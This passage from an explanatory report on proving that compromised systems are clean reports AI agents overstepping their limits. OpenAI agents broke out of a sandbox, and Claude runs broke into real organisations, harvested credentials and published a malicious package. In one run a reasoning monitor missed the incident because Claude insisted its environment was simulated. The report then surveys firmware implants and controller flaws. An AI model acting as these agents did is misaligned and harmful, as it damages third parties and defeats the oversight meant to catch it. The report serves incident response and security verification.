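Most of these finds don't appear to be left over from July. The July agents had to break out of a sandbox to reach the internet, but the researchers Nolan spoke to think a separate group of agents, which had permission to use the web, was responsible for the wiki and the other sites. Asymmetric thinks the agents it traced had been researching public health data. Zahn, in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, attributes the activity behind OpenAI's notifications to training and testing in general.

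So the September reports are not good evidence that the July clean-up failed at what it attempted. OpenAI had stopped one evaluation and one family of models. Agents doing other work on other models were outside that effort, so even a perfect clean-up would have left them running.

Estimates of the July incident's size also grew. Early accounts had one or two agents attacking Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), and the investigators from METR and Redwood Research raised the number to about 700.

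Some of the apparent growth came from late disclosure. OpenAI knew about the Medicare access for more than a month before the public did, and it may have known about the wiki for longer. The dates of the news reports are therefore a poor guide to how well OpenAI searched. But outsiders judging a claim of removal still can't tell whether a company has failed to find something or has found it and not reported it.

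### Anthropic: the batch missing from the review

Anthropic started a search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI said its models were behind the Hugging Face break-in. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have had internet access, and found three incidents within a day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them. In each, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open, and Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them by 30 July, and neither had noticed the break-in.

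In August, while putting together transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff found a batch from runs that also had internet access, which the first review had missed. Anthropic says it had relied on an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, whereas the July post had dated the earliest incidents to April.

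In the January run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator-level access to another organisation's system. It collected further credentials and changed account settings to make the system easier to reach, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. A clean-up should reverse changes like these, but Anthropic didn't know it had anything to warn the owner about until about seven months later.

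Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out milder ones.

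Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts did not cover everything its models had done. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had overstepped the limits of a hacking exercise in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that those actions affected real people and organisations. Anthropic handled the case separately from its scan, presumably because the institute had run the tests and kept the records. A developer that searches only its own files can miss what its model did on someone else's computers.

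METR agreed to investigate the four incidents independently. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to staff, who may share confidential information. METR had apparently published no findings by early December 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a separate question, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative for that assessment, saying it could help competitors. Evidence about break-ins may be less commercially sensitive, but even a thorough outside review can evidently leave readers unable to check much of it.

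### Copies that deletion doesn't reach

One of the first three incidents shows why finding the original isn't enough. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python users install software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it.

Taking the package off PyPI prevented further downloads, but it did not affect the 15 systems that already had a copy. It also couldn't recover the credentials the package had sent out from one of them, a security company's scanner. Claude used those credentials to get into the company's live database. Full removal would require contacting the owners of every system that fetched the package, having them delete their copies, and replacing any credentials the package could have read.

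This case was fairly mild. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to look for malware and routinely discard dangerous files. If ordinary developers had installed the package, some copies would probably have ended up in backups or other software. The count of 15 excludes any server that stored the package without running it.

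Likewise, when a developer withdraws a downloadable model from its site, everyone who has already downloaded it still has a working copy.

### What a clean sample can rule out

An inspector who can't examine every machine may check a random sample. Suppose the inspector tests 300 of an operator's 10,000 servers, chosen at random, with a method that never misses an infection, and finds none. If a share p of the servers is infected, the chance that n randomly chosen servers are all clean is about (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher share would have produced at least one infected server in more than 95% of such samples.

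The bound is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. We can solve for it by taking natural logarithms of both sides. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. With 300 clean servers the bound is 1%, so the inspector can't rule out about 100 infected servers among the 10,000.

That may be good enough for estimating how widespread an infection is, but it is nearly useless for showing removal, because even one infected server can be too many. If exactly one of the 10,000 servers is infected, the chance that a sample includes it equals the share of servers sampled, so the inspector would have to test 9,500 servers to have a 95% chance of finding it.

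Real tests also miss some infections. If a test detects a share s of the infected machines it examines, the bound rises to 3/(n × s). With a test that catches 80% of infections, 300 clean results are compatible with up to about 125 infected servers, and with one that catches half, up to about 200. Testing every server removes the sampling error, but the test can still miss infections. If four of the 10,000 servers are infected and the test catches half of infections, it will miss all four about 6% of the time.

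This arithmetic assumes that each miss happens by chance, which is optimistic. Anthropic checked whether some newer monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have caught its incidents. They would have missed the one with the PyPI package, because Claude kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated this as true. A monitor with that weakness would probably miss other runs with similar reasoning, however many times someone repeated the check.

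Anthropic's wide scan found all four incidents that the company already knew about, which is some evidence that the method works. But four is a small sample, and a method that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The known incidents may also have been easier to find than any that remain. Claude reviewed only the transcripts that the initial scan flagged, so it did not read the other roughly 472 million.

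### Machines missing from the list

Anthropic's first review missed the January incident because its list of runs was incomplete. The company examined all 141,006 runs on the list, so sampling error played no part. Nobody could have estimated the number of missing incidents from the rate on the list, because the company had deliberately started with the runs most likely to have gone wrong. Six of the 141,006 runs had attacked real systems (four of them hit the same organisation). At that rate, 481 million transcripts would contain about 20,000 such runs, but Anthropic's wide scan turned up only seven.

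The 3/n rule applies only to machines that the inspector could have picked. If an operator has 10,200 servers but its inventory lists 10,000, a perfect test of every listed server gives no information about the other 200, all of which could be infected. A larger sample or a better test doesn't help. Someone has to find the unlisted servers another way, such as through purchase records or network traffic. The model checkpoint that OpenAI found on 29 July, after staff had reported the whole family shut down, was probably missed because of a gap like this. Anthropic discovered its own gap because it had to assemble the records again for somebody else, which is a decent reason to have a second team build the inventory from scratch.

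Incomplete lists also explain much of what outsiders found about OpenAI. The July response concentrated on one evaluation, while most of the sites reported later came from other workloads. The counts of 12 and 55 can't be used to estimate a total, because researchers found only sites where agents had left publicly visible traces. OpenAI's own logs are a better source for a full list, since its agents sent their requests from computers that it ran or rented. That works only if the company kept the logs and the agents couldn't alter them.

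Comparing two lists can give a rough estimate of how much both missed. Suppose OpenAI's list has 100 organisations, Asymmetric's has 55, and 50 appear on both. OpenAI would then have found about 91% of the organisations Asymmetric found. If its 100 organisations are also about 91% of the total, the total is around 110. If only 11 appeared on both, OpenAI would have found 20% of Asymmetric's list, and the estimate would be 500. This assumes the two searches were independent, which is unlikely here because both would tend to find the busiest sites first. That would increase the overlap, so the true total would probably be higher than the estimate.

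## LoJax and other implants in boot and disk firmware

An inspector with a complete list of machines can still miss something by not checking all of each machine's storage. The best-known example is LoJax, which the Slovak security company ESET (2018) reported as the first rootkit found in real use in a computer's boot firmware. ESET linked it to Sednit, a hacking group also known as Fancy Bear, which the US Department of Justice blames for the 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee. LoJax was used mostly against government bodies in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe.

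LoJax sat in the flash chip on the motherboard that holds the boot firmware, which on modern computers follows a standard called UEFI. When an infected machine started, the altered firmware put the group's ordinary malware on the Windows disk and made sure it ran. Reinstalling Windows therefore removed the malware only until the next start. Replacing the disk didn't help either, because the firmware would write the same files to the new one.

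ESET's white paper *LoJax* (2018) gives two reliable remedies. An administrator can reflash the chip, overwriting it with a clean firmware image made for that motherboard, or replace the motherboard. An ordinary firmware update may also work, but only if it rewrites the whole region of the chip that holds the boot firmware. An "update successful" message doesn't necessarily mean that it did.

In October 2018, ESET corrected its white paper's advice on remedies because Secure Boot would not have protected against LoJax. Secure Boot checks the signatures of the software a machine starts, but the checking code is in the same flash chip as LoJax, so Secure Boot offers no protection once someone has altered that chip.

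ESET found the implant through files on the disk. The group had been using altered copies of LoJack, a commercial anti-theft program, since at least early 2017, and another security company described these copies in May 2018. On some targeted machines, ESET found the copies alongside tools for reading and rewriting firmware, and it later confirmed altered firmware in at least one case. If the group had deleted its tools, researchers would have had much less reason to examine the firmware chip.

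On a couple of machines, the altered LoJack program was the only Sednit malware present. ESET thinks the group kept the program as a backup in case they lost their other access. A response team could have removed all the group's main tools and watched for months without seeing any return, while the backup was still in place.

The real LoJack also has a module in the firmware of many laptops, so that a thief can't remove it by reinstalling Windows. Firmware code that survives a reinstall is therefore not proof of an intruder, and a checker needs to know what the manufacturer put there.

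### Disk firmware

Disks have their own firmware. In *Equation Group* (2015), the Russian security company Kaspersky reported that it had recovered two software modules for reprogramming the firmware of more than a dozen popular brands of hard drive. The modules belonged to a group that press reports linked to the NSA.

A drive's firmware carries out every read and write, including those meant to wipe the drive. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did the NSA embed spyware in your computer?* relays a description of a hidden storage area that survived "military-grade disk wiping and formatting". Overwriting a disk reaches only the areas that the firmware makes available, and the only confirmation that the overwriting took place comes from the firmware itself.

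This makes disk firmware harder to clean than a motherboard chip. Checking or replacing the firmware also depends on the firmware itself, so Kaspersky concluded that nobody could verify or reliably reload it, and that buying a new drive was easier and cheaper. It isn't known how long the modules went unnoticed. VandenBrink, writing for SANS, dates the group's malware to 2001, but that date is for the group's tools in general.

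### MoonBounce and CosmicStrand

MoonBounce, which Kaspersky described in January 2022, was another implant in the motherboard's flash chip. Kaspersky found it through logs from a firmware scanner that its products had included since the start of 2019. The implant survived formatting or replacing the disk. Everything it started ran in memory and left nothing on the disk, so a forensic examiner could not have found the infection even from a perfect copy of the disk.

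MoonBounce was also hard to spot in the chip because it altered an existing firmware component, whereas LoJax added a new one. A check that only listed the components would have found nothing unusual. Kaspersky detected the implant on a single machine in spring 2021. The servers behind the operation had been running since at least March 2020, so the implant may have gone unnoticed for about a year, but nobody has established when the infection began.

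CosmicStrand went unnoticed for much longer. According to Kaspersky's *CosmicStrand*, published in July 2022, the implant was used in the firmware of some Gigabyte and ASUS motherboards from the end of 2016. The Chinese company Qihoo360 described an early version in 2017, a year before ESET announced LoJax as the first of its kind, but most Western security firms didn't take notice, according to Packet Storm's *Discovery Of New UEFI Rootkit Exposes An Ugly Truth*.

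The known servers that controlled CosmicStrand were reachable only from December 2016 to June 2017 and from March to July 2020. Somebody watching an infected machine throughout 2018 might therefore have seen at most failed attempts to reach a server, although the implant was still in the chip. Kaspersky thinks it more likely that other versions and servers, still undiscovered, were active between those periods. Either way, a year without visible activity would have been poor evidence that the implant had been removed.

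CosmicStrand survives reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disk. Kaspersky's staff recommended reflashing the motherboard, or replacing it and then reinstalling Windows. A reader pointed out that the new board might be infected too, and the staff agreed that no method was completely safe. The worry was reasonable because Qihoo360's report suggested that one victim had bought an infected board from a second-hand seller, although Kaspersky couldn't confirm it. Replacing a part removes anything stored in it, but the operator then has to trust the new part's supplier.

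### BlackLotus

BlackLotus is a bootkit, malware that runs during start-up before the operating system loads. It is often grouped with LoJax, but its files are on the disk, in a small partition that holds the computer's start-up programs. ESET's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit* (2023) reports that someone had been selling it on hacking forums for $5,000 since at least October 2022. ESET noticed one of BlackLotus's ordinary Windows components in data from customers' machines late that year, so the malware went undetected for a few months at most after going on sale.

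A disk is much easier to clean than a chip, but official advice on BlackLotus differs on how much of the disk to clean. Microsoft's incident responders recommend reformatting both the Windows partition and the boot partition, or restoring a clean backup that includes both. Reinstalling Windows only on its own partition may leave the bootkit in the boot partition. In its *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* (2023), the NSA calls for completely reimaging any machine that has started from the malware.

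BlackLotus adds its makers' signing key to the list of keys that the machine accepts during start-up. That list is stored on the motherboard, not the disk, so reinstalling Windows leaves the key in place. ESET therefore advises both reinstalling Windows and removing the key. Removing the key requires someone to be physically present while the machine starts. A leftover key does nothing by itself, but someone could use it later, as happened with the signing key that OpenAI's agents took.

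Security updates don't remove the BlackLotus bootkit either. Microsoft could block new infections by withdrawing trust from the old boot programs that the bootkit uses to get in, but ESET says existing infections would keep working.

### What each clean-up reaches

A removal leaves in place any code stored below the lowest layer it rewrites. A computer also stores code in several separate components, so rewriting the lowest layer of one may not affect code in another. The table shows what each removal step would do on its own, given where each implant was stored.

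| Step | LoJax, MoonBounce, CosmicStrand | Equation Group disk firmware | BlackLotus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstall Windows on its own partition | Remains | Remains | May remain |
| Reformat every partition | Remains | Remains | Removed, except its key |
| Replace the disk | Remains | Removed | Removed, except its key |
| Reflash the motherboard's boot firmware | Removed | Remains | Remains |

No single step removes all of these implants. Reflashing the motherboard is the deepest clean-up most administrators would consider, but it doesn't change the drive's firmware, and replacing the drive leaves the motherboard's firmware in place. A thorough removal has to cover both, along with every other server component that has its own firmware.

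It's safer to reflash the motherboard before reinstalling the system. If an administrator reinstalls first, the infected firmware may put malware on the fresh system before the reflash. That malware is an ordinary file on the disk, so the reflash won't remove it.

BlackLotus takes up only about 80 kilobytes on disk, so an inspector who looks for model weights by searching for large files or large transfers would miss it.

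### Reading a suspect chip

Infected firmware could return a clean copy of itself to a program that checks it, just as a compromised drive or operating system could return a false list of files.

A firmware implant could fake the readout that a scanner on the same machine receives, but this didn't happen with MoonBounce. Kaspersky's scanner ran on the infected machine and still detected the altered firmware, so this kind of check is well worth running. That detection doesn't show that such checks usually work, because researchers only know about the implants that somebody found, and an implant that faked its own readout would be much less likely to be found.

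Microsoft found that while the BlackLotus malware is active, any attempt to read its protected boot files produces an error. The error reveals the malware, because a healthy machine would return the files' digests. An implant that returned the digests of the original files would be harder to catch. iLOBleed, an implant in a server's management controller, used a related deception when it faked a firmware update.

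An inspector can get around this by reading the storage without using the suspect layer. They can move a disk to a clean computer to examine its boot partition, or attach a separate reader directly to a motherboard's flash chip and compare the contents with the manufacturer's image. This is slow because someone has to open each machine. Moving the disk doesn't help when the drive's own firmware is suspect, because the firmware moves with it. Kaspersky's advice to throw the drive away is therefore sensible, and destroying drives supports a claim of removal better than wiping them does.

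Rewriting the firmware has a similar weakness. Kaspersky suggests reflashing a motherboard through its BIOS menu or with the manufacturer's utility, both of which normally run on the suspect machine. This is probably enough against CosmicStrand, but an inspector who has to convince a sceptical outsider would do better to write to the chip directly and then read it back with separate equipment.

### Boot-level malware and flaws since 2025

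The newer boot-level malware resembles BlackLotus more than LoJax. Kaspersky's *New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting Baton Drop* (October 2026) described a bootkit that uses the same flaw as BlackLotus. The flaw was still useful to attackers more than four years after Microsoft fixed it in January 2022. HybridPetya, a 2025 copycat of the destructive Petya malware, can also compromise the boot process. The firmware security company Binarly (2026) notes that ESET discovered it on VirusTotal, a site where people share suspicious files, so its discovery does not show that it had infected anyone.

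The implants described so far target Windows, while most AI models run on Linux servers, but Linux is vulnerable too. ESET's *Bootkitty* describes a working prototype of a Linux bootkit, the first of its kind. The prototype came from a training programme for security students, not from an attack, according to SecurityWeek's *Prototype UEFI Bootkit is South Korean University Project; LogoFAIL Exploit Discovered*.

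Other recent reports describe flaws that could let an implant in, but these flaws are not evidence that one exists. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) identified 11 old boot programs that most machines still trusted because Microsoft had signed them. ESET reported them in February 2026 and Microsoft revoked them on 9 June. In late October researchers disclosed a flaw in EDK II, code that many manufacturers build their boot firmware from. Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026) relays a severity rating of 9.5 out of 10 and says that most server vendors use the affected firmware. Fadilpašić's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* (2026) reported that patched code was already available. That code protects a server only after the manufacturer issues an update and the operator installs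 it.

These flaws matter for removal because reflashing restores the manufacturer's firmware, including its flaws. Binarly analysed 80,000 firmware images and found at least one high-severity flaw in 98% of the firmware released in 2025, although the average number of flaws is falling. About a quarter of the images were for machines that had received no new firmware for two years. Reflashing one of those machines may remove an implant but leave the flaw that let it in.

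### What the agencies advise

The NSA's advice on BlackLotus is mostly about monitoring the boot partition. The partition's contents rarely change, so administrators should set their security tools to flag any unexpected file there. If one appears, they should keep the machine from restarting until they have restored the partition to a known good state, because a restart could run the malware. The NSA adds that a machine's security chip can record signs of the infection but can't prevent it. The agency also rejects press descriptions of BlackLotus as "unkillable".

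This is good advice for bootkits such as BlackLotus, which the guide says is not a firmware implant. It wouldn't have caught LoJax or MoonBounce, because they were not in the boot partition. NIST's resiliency guidelines rely largely on manufacturers to build in ways to detect altered firmware and restore a good copy. An operator whose servers lack these features has to use a scanner or examine the chips from outside.

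### How rare are they?

Many operators would reply that firmware implants are too rare and too expensive to worry about. The companies that found them mostly agree that they are rare. ESET was confident that Sednit used LoJax much less than its other malware. Kaspersky found MoonBounce on one machine, called CosmicStrand "quite rare", and thought the Equation Group had probably used its disk module only a few times. Reprogramming a drive also takes detailed knowledge of its manufacturer's private code, which few groups could obtain.

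Attackers also have less need for firmware implants now that bootkits exist. ESET says that a bootkit can do almost everything a firmware implant can without getting past the flash chip's protections. The BlackLotus bootkit cost $5,000, which ordinary criminals could afford. The availability of bootkits is bad for security in general but fairly good for removal, because a full reformat erases nearly all of them.

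The counts depend on how much people searched, and hardly anyone was searching. In 2018 ESET wrote that few products could scan boot firmware for malicious modules. Kaspersky's scanner was only three years old when the company published its report on MoonBounce, and it covers only computers that run Kaspersky's products. Kaspersky called the discoveries evidence of "a blind spot in our industry". CosmicStrand best supports this view, since it went largely unnoticed for more than five years. The victims Kaspersky could identify were private individuals using its free product, which doesn't fit the idea that attackers save such implants for government targets.

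The evidence is good enough to rule out the possibility that a large share of home and office PCs have firmware implants, since scanners would probably have found many more. It is much weaker for the servers in AI data centres, which are a small part of what antivirus companies see.

Even a very low infection rate can matter to a large operator. If one server in 100,000 had an implant, and infections were independent, an operator with 10,000 servers would have about a 10% chance of having at least one infected server. Infections aren't independent, though, because attackers choose their targets. A company with valuable model weights has more in common with the government bodies that Sednit targeted than with a randomly chosen PC owner.

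For a company retiring an old model that nobody is trying to steal, opening every server to read its chips would waste money, and reflashing the firmware is a cheaper precaution. When the owner of a second-hand computer shop asked Kaspersky's staff how to check his motherboards, they told him to flash all of them with the official firmware, which they called good practice anyway. An operator can do the same when decommissioning servers, without first deciding whether any are infected. The case for checking the chips from outside and destroying the drives is much stronger if a government or a determined intruder might want the model back.

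## iLOBleed: a server controller that faked its own update

Reflashing a server's boot firmware and destroying its drives still leaves the management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to control the server remotely. Nearly every enterprise server has one, according to TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026). AI hardware does too, and some of Nvidia's systems use controller software based on OpenBMC, an open-source project.

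Controllers matter for removal because rebuilds often go through them. Many data centres use them to install operating systems automatically on large numbers of machines, as The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021) notes. An intruder who controls the controller therefore has access to the clean copy before it reaches the server. Some controllers can also rewrite the boot firmware, so an implant there could undo a reflash of the motherboard. *The iLOBleed Implant*, by Eclypsium, which sells firmware security tools, cites an analysis in which controllers offered a way to take over an organisation's entire cloud of more than 25,000 virtual machines.

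### The update that never happened

On 28 December 2021 the Tehran security firm Amnpardaz reported an implant it named iLOBleed in iLO, the management controller in Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) servers. The firm had been investigating incidents in Iran since 2020. iLOBleed was the first known malware in iLO's firmware, and it remained after the server's operating system was reinstalled.

When an administrator tried to update the controller, iLOBleed blocked the update and imitated a successful one. SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers* quotes Amnpardaz's description of an upgrade "with all the right messages and logs". The implant also extracted the new firmware's version number and displayed it wherever an administrator would expect to see it. An audit that collected version numbers from every controller would have recorded the infected ones as up to date.

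The login page of an infected controller displayed version number 2.55 but had the design of version 2.30. HPE had redesigned the page between those versions, and the implant's makers hadn't copied the new design. Amnpardaz recommended looking for this mismatch but warned that the attackers might correct it.

The attackers also drew attention to themselves by using iLOBleed to wipe the servers' disks. They set it to repeat the wipe at intervals, so a reinstalled server would lose its data again. Amnpardaz called this a "blatant mistake" for such an expensive tool. An implant that only kept access open would have given administrators far less reason to suspect the controller. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers or established how they got the implant onto the servers.

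### HPE's reply

HPE (2022) replied on 6 January that the implant relied on a flaw in the controller's fourth generation, iLO 4, that the company had disclosed and patched in 2017. It told customers to install the update and said that iLO 2, 3 and 5 were not affected.

An Amnpardaz employee answered on 14 January in *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a thread on HPE's customer forum. The employee wrote that if a controller was already infected, the implant would fake the update and the owner would notice nothing wrong. Updating before an infection didn't guarantee protection either, because most HPE servers let someone reinstall an older, vulnerable version. Servers with iLO 5 had a setting to prevent this, but it was off by default. The employee added that Amnpardaz had seen attacks on the firmware of fully patched servers from several generations, including those with iLO 5,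 although it had found iLOBleed only in iLO 4.

HPE was probably right about the flaw, and its advice was good for servers that were still clean but didn't help owners find or remove an existing infection. HPE revised its advisory twice, the second time on 10 February, and still advised customers to update. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer group that warns owners of vulnerable systems, also recommended updating to the latest firmware. Its case file, Hulshof's *DIVD-2021-00039*, gives this advice on the same page as its description of the faked updates.

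### What a component's own report is worth

A component's favorable report on itself is almost no evidence if the component may be compromised. Bayes' rule measures how much evidence it provides. Let p be the chance that a controller has an implant before any check, and f the share of implants that would pass the check. If clean controllers always pass, the chance that a passing controller has an implant is pf / (pf + 1 − p).

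Suppose the chance that a controller contains an implant is 1 in 1,000, and the check is whether the controller reports a successful update. If every implant fakes that report, as iLOBleed did, a report of success leaves the chance at 1 in 1,000. If half of them do, it lowers the chance to about 1 in 2,000. An outside reading of the chip that misses only 1% of implants would lower the chance from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000 if it found none.

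A report of a failed update, or a new version number on an old page, is still good evidence that something is wrong. A success message is also decent evidence against ordinary faults, such as a power cut halfway through an update, because those faults don't produce false success messages. Operators should therefore keep collecting these reports, but a removal certificate based on them is much better evidence against accidents than against intruders.

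Checking what a controller does is somewhat better than reading its version number, because an implant then has to imitate the new firmware's behaviour as well. A determined attacker could still do this. After iLOBleed, Eclypsium said it was adding checks of this kind to its products.

### Cloudborne: rented servers that kept their changes

Management controllers also cause problems when a server changes hands. Cloud companies rent out "bare-metal" servers, each to one customer at a time. Dozens of customers may have direct control of the same hardware over time, according to Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019).

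Eclypsium tested the handover at SoftLayer, IBM's cloud service. Its researchers rented a server with a Supermicro controller, confirmed that the controller's firmware was up to date and recorded the machine's serial numbers, as MacSurfer's *Supermicro hardware weaknesses let researchers backdoor an IBM cloud server* recounts. They changed the firmware and returned the server, and the change survived the provider's clean-up. Eclypsium named the problem Cloudborne. The company's founder, who was selling a remedy, called it "a huge industry issue" in an interview with Sheridan (2019), in *'Cloudborne'*. Any provider that wipes the disks but ignores the controller will have the same problem.

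IBM acknowledged in a notice, reposted as Symmetrical Data Security's *Vulnerability involving IBM Cloud Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Firmware* (2019), that a customer could overwrite a controller's firmware and use it against the next customer. IBM responded by reflashing every controller with factory firmware before passing the server on, including controllers that already reported up-to-date firmware. It was right to include those controllers, because doing so meant it no longer relied on a controller's report to decide which machines needed cleaning.

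According to Tech Monitor, Eclypsium still had unauthorised access to a server in IBM's cloud on the morning of 26 February 2019, despite the reported reflashing. This doesn't necessarily mean reflashing failed, because IBM had promised to do it between customers and may not have reached that machine yet. A more lasting worry is that an implant like iLOBleed could also fake a reflash if the old firmware handles it.

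IBM now advertises bare-metal servers with Nvidia processors for AI work, so the same question arises when an AI developer shuts down a model on rented machines. The developer can delete the weights and return the servers, but it can't check them after that, and anything left in a controller could affect the provider and possibly the next customer. A developer that moves to newly rented servers after an incident may likewise receive hardware that somebody else has altered. In either case, the contract should specify who reflashes the controllers, how they do it, and what record the customer gets.

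### Controller flaws in 2025 and 2026

iLOBleed could look like a curiosity from one country and one product line. Since then, there has been official confirmation that attackers exploit controllers elsewhere. In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, controller firmware that the company AMI supplies to many server makers. The flaw let attackers get past the login remotely. On 25 June CISA (2025) added it to its catalogue of flaws known to be exploited, citing evidence of active exploitation. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* says no controller flaw had appeared there before.

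US federal agencies had until 16 July 2025 to apply the vendor's mitigations or stop using the product, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, the official record of the flaw. Complying prevents new attacks through the flaw, but an agency that complied could still have an implant from the months before, because the patch doesn't detect existing implants.

The Supermicro flaws are more awkward for removal, because they affected the check that decides whether an update is genuine. Supermicro needed three attempts to repair it, as Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, reports for the security company Binarly:

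| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The first flaw became public, and Binarly got around the fix |
| September 2025 | Two further flaws became public, and Binarly got around those fixes as well |
| January 2026 | Supermicro released new patches, and Binarly confirmed that they worked on the two boards it examined |

While the check was broken, a controller could accept altered firmware as genuine. On one of the boards, Binarly's altered firmware ran even with the hardware root-of-trust feature enabled. Someone who reflashed a controller in late 2025 and saw the update pass its signature check would have had weaker evidence than they thought that the firmware was genuine. There is no sign that criminals used these flaws, and GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists exploitation of one of them as "none". Ivanov also notes that Supermicro kept the same signing keys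 throughout. The new firmware rejects the old versions for other reasons, but he would have preferred new keys.

In June 2026 Supermicro disclosed another flaw, found by the security team at CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing for AI. The flaw affects 23 motherboards and can let an attacker with administrator rights permanently compromise the controller. Needing those rights is a real barrier for strangers, but not for a previous tenant or an intruder who already has them. At the time, Supermicro was still testing fixed firmware on the affected products and knew of no malicious use of the flaw.

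Other makers' controllers have similar flaws. *Lights Out BMC Research*, from the security company runZero, lists eight affected controller products, including those of HPE, Dell, Supermicro and AMI. In August 2026 runZero's founder, HD Moore, reported more than 86,000 controllers exposed to the public internet, 54% of them with at least one critical flaw. Inside corporate networks, nearly 29% of 126,761 controllers had at least one. As many as 75,000 of the exposed controllers had a password flaw from 2013. About a week earlier, *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (Plumb, 2026) reported that another team had counted just over 36,000 controllers with what appears to be the same flaw. Since two teams' internet scans can differ by a factor of two, operators should be wary of relying on a single scan to list their own controllers.

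These figures are counts of vulnerable controllers, and nobody knows how many have implants. They do suggest that an operator can't assume its controllers were well maintained before the removal began.

### Protect, detect, recover

In NIST's resiliency guidelines, Regenscheid recommends that manufacturers build protection, detection and recovery into each device. For protection, the device accepts new firmware only through an update process that checks the manufacturer's signature. For detection, trusted code checks the installed firmware for unauthorised changes, ideally before that firmware runs. For recovery, the device restores a good copy in a way that the damaged firmware can't block.

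A controller built this way should have rejected iLOBleed's altered firmware. If the implant got in anyway, the check at the next start should have found it, and recovery would have replaced it without relying on the infected firmware. The older iLO controllers had no hardware root of trust on which to base such a check.

The Supermicro episode is a good argument for having all three, since protection alone failed repeatedly over a year. Downgrades are another gap, because an old version of the firmware still carries the manufacturer's genuine signature. A device that checks only signatures will accept it, flaws included. The device also needs a rule against installing older versions, which the owner had to turn on in HPE's servers.

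Detection works only if the firmware being examined cannot alter the code that checks it. Otherwise, an implant could fake the result, as iLOBleed faked its update. Some manufacturers therefore run the check on a separate security chip. This is an improvement because the chip is a smaller component to trust, but an outsider still has to believe what it reports.

### Reading the controller's chip

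An inspector can avoid that problem by reading the controller's memory chip with separate equipment while the server is off, as with a motherboard's flash chip. The suspect firmware never runs, so it can't fake the reading.

In early 2022, owners of HPE servers had nothing close to this. "In fact, there is no way to verify it at all," the Amnpardaz employee wrote on HPE's forum. Two weeks later, the firm released a free scanner. According to Padvish's *What is iLO?*, a page for Amnpardaz's own security products, the scanner copies the firmware and checks it against a list of genuine versions. This is much stronger than reading a version number, because an implant would have to store or reconstruct every byte it had replaced, on a device with little room to spare. That deception is still possible if the scanner gets its copy through the controller, and only outside equipment can rule it out.

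Even a perfect reading of the chip has limits. The inspector needs a trustworthy reference image from the manufacturer to compare it with. Part of the chip holds settings and logs that differ between servers, so there is no reference for that part, and erasing it is safest. An old, vulnerable version will match its own reference image, so the inspector must also check that the version is current. The result applies only to the moment of reading, because someone could change the firmware again if the server goes back on the network before the handover.

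A large operator can reasonably compromise by reflashing every controller and then reading a random sample of the chips from outside. A sample of a few hundred is enough to test whether the reflashing worked in general, and would probably have revealed iLOBleed faking updates across a fleet. But a sample can easily miss a single implant, so every machine that held the weights, or that an intruder is known to have reached, needs to be read individually.

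## Ivanti, Barracuda and Cisco appliances: resets, integrity checks and replacement

Network security appliances are harder to examine than ordinary servers, which owners can at least open to read the chips. These appliances are computers that a vendor sells to do one job, such as filtering email or letting staff log in from home. The vendor controls the software and often encrypts the storage, so the owner mostly depends on the vendor's methods for deciding whether a device is clean.

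Appliances belong in the inventory for an AI removal because they sit between an organisation's network and the internet and often store passwords for the machines behind them. Someone who keeps control of one may be able to get back into the network after the operator has rebuilt every server.

### Ivanti: a checker that passed compromised devices

Ivanti's Connect Secure is a gateway that remote staff use to reach their employer's internal network. The security company Volexity noticed intruders exploiting it in early December 2023, and Ivanti disclosed the first two flaws on 10 January 2024. Intruders soon found a way around a temporary fix, and Ivanti did not have patched software for every supported version until 14 February.

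Ivanti offered its Integrity Checker Tool to help owners find out which devices the intruders had already reached. The tool compares the folders and file digests on a running device with a list for that version of the software. One version is built into the device, and the other is a separate package that doesn't rely on the device's software libraries. Ivanti says the tool can't treat frequently changing files the same way as the rest. It also doesn't scan for malware, and it may miss an intruder who has put everything back as it was.

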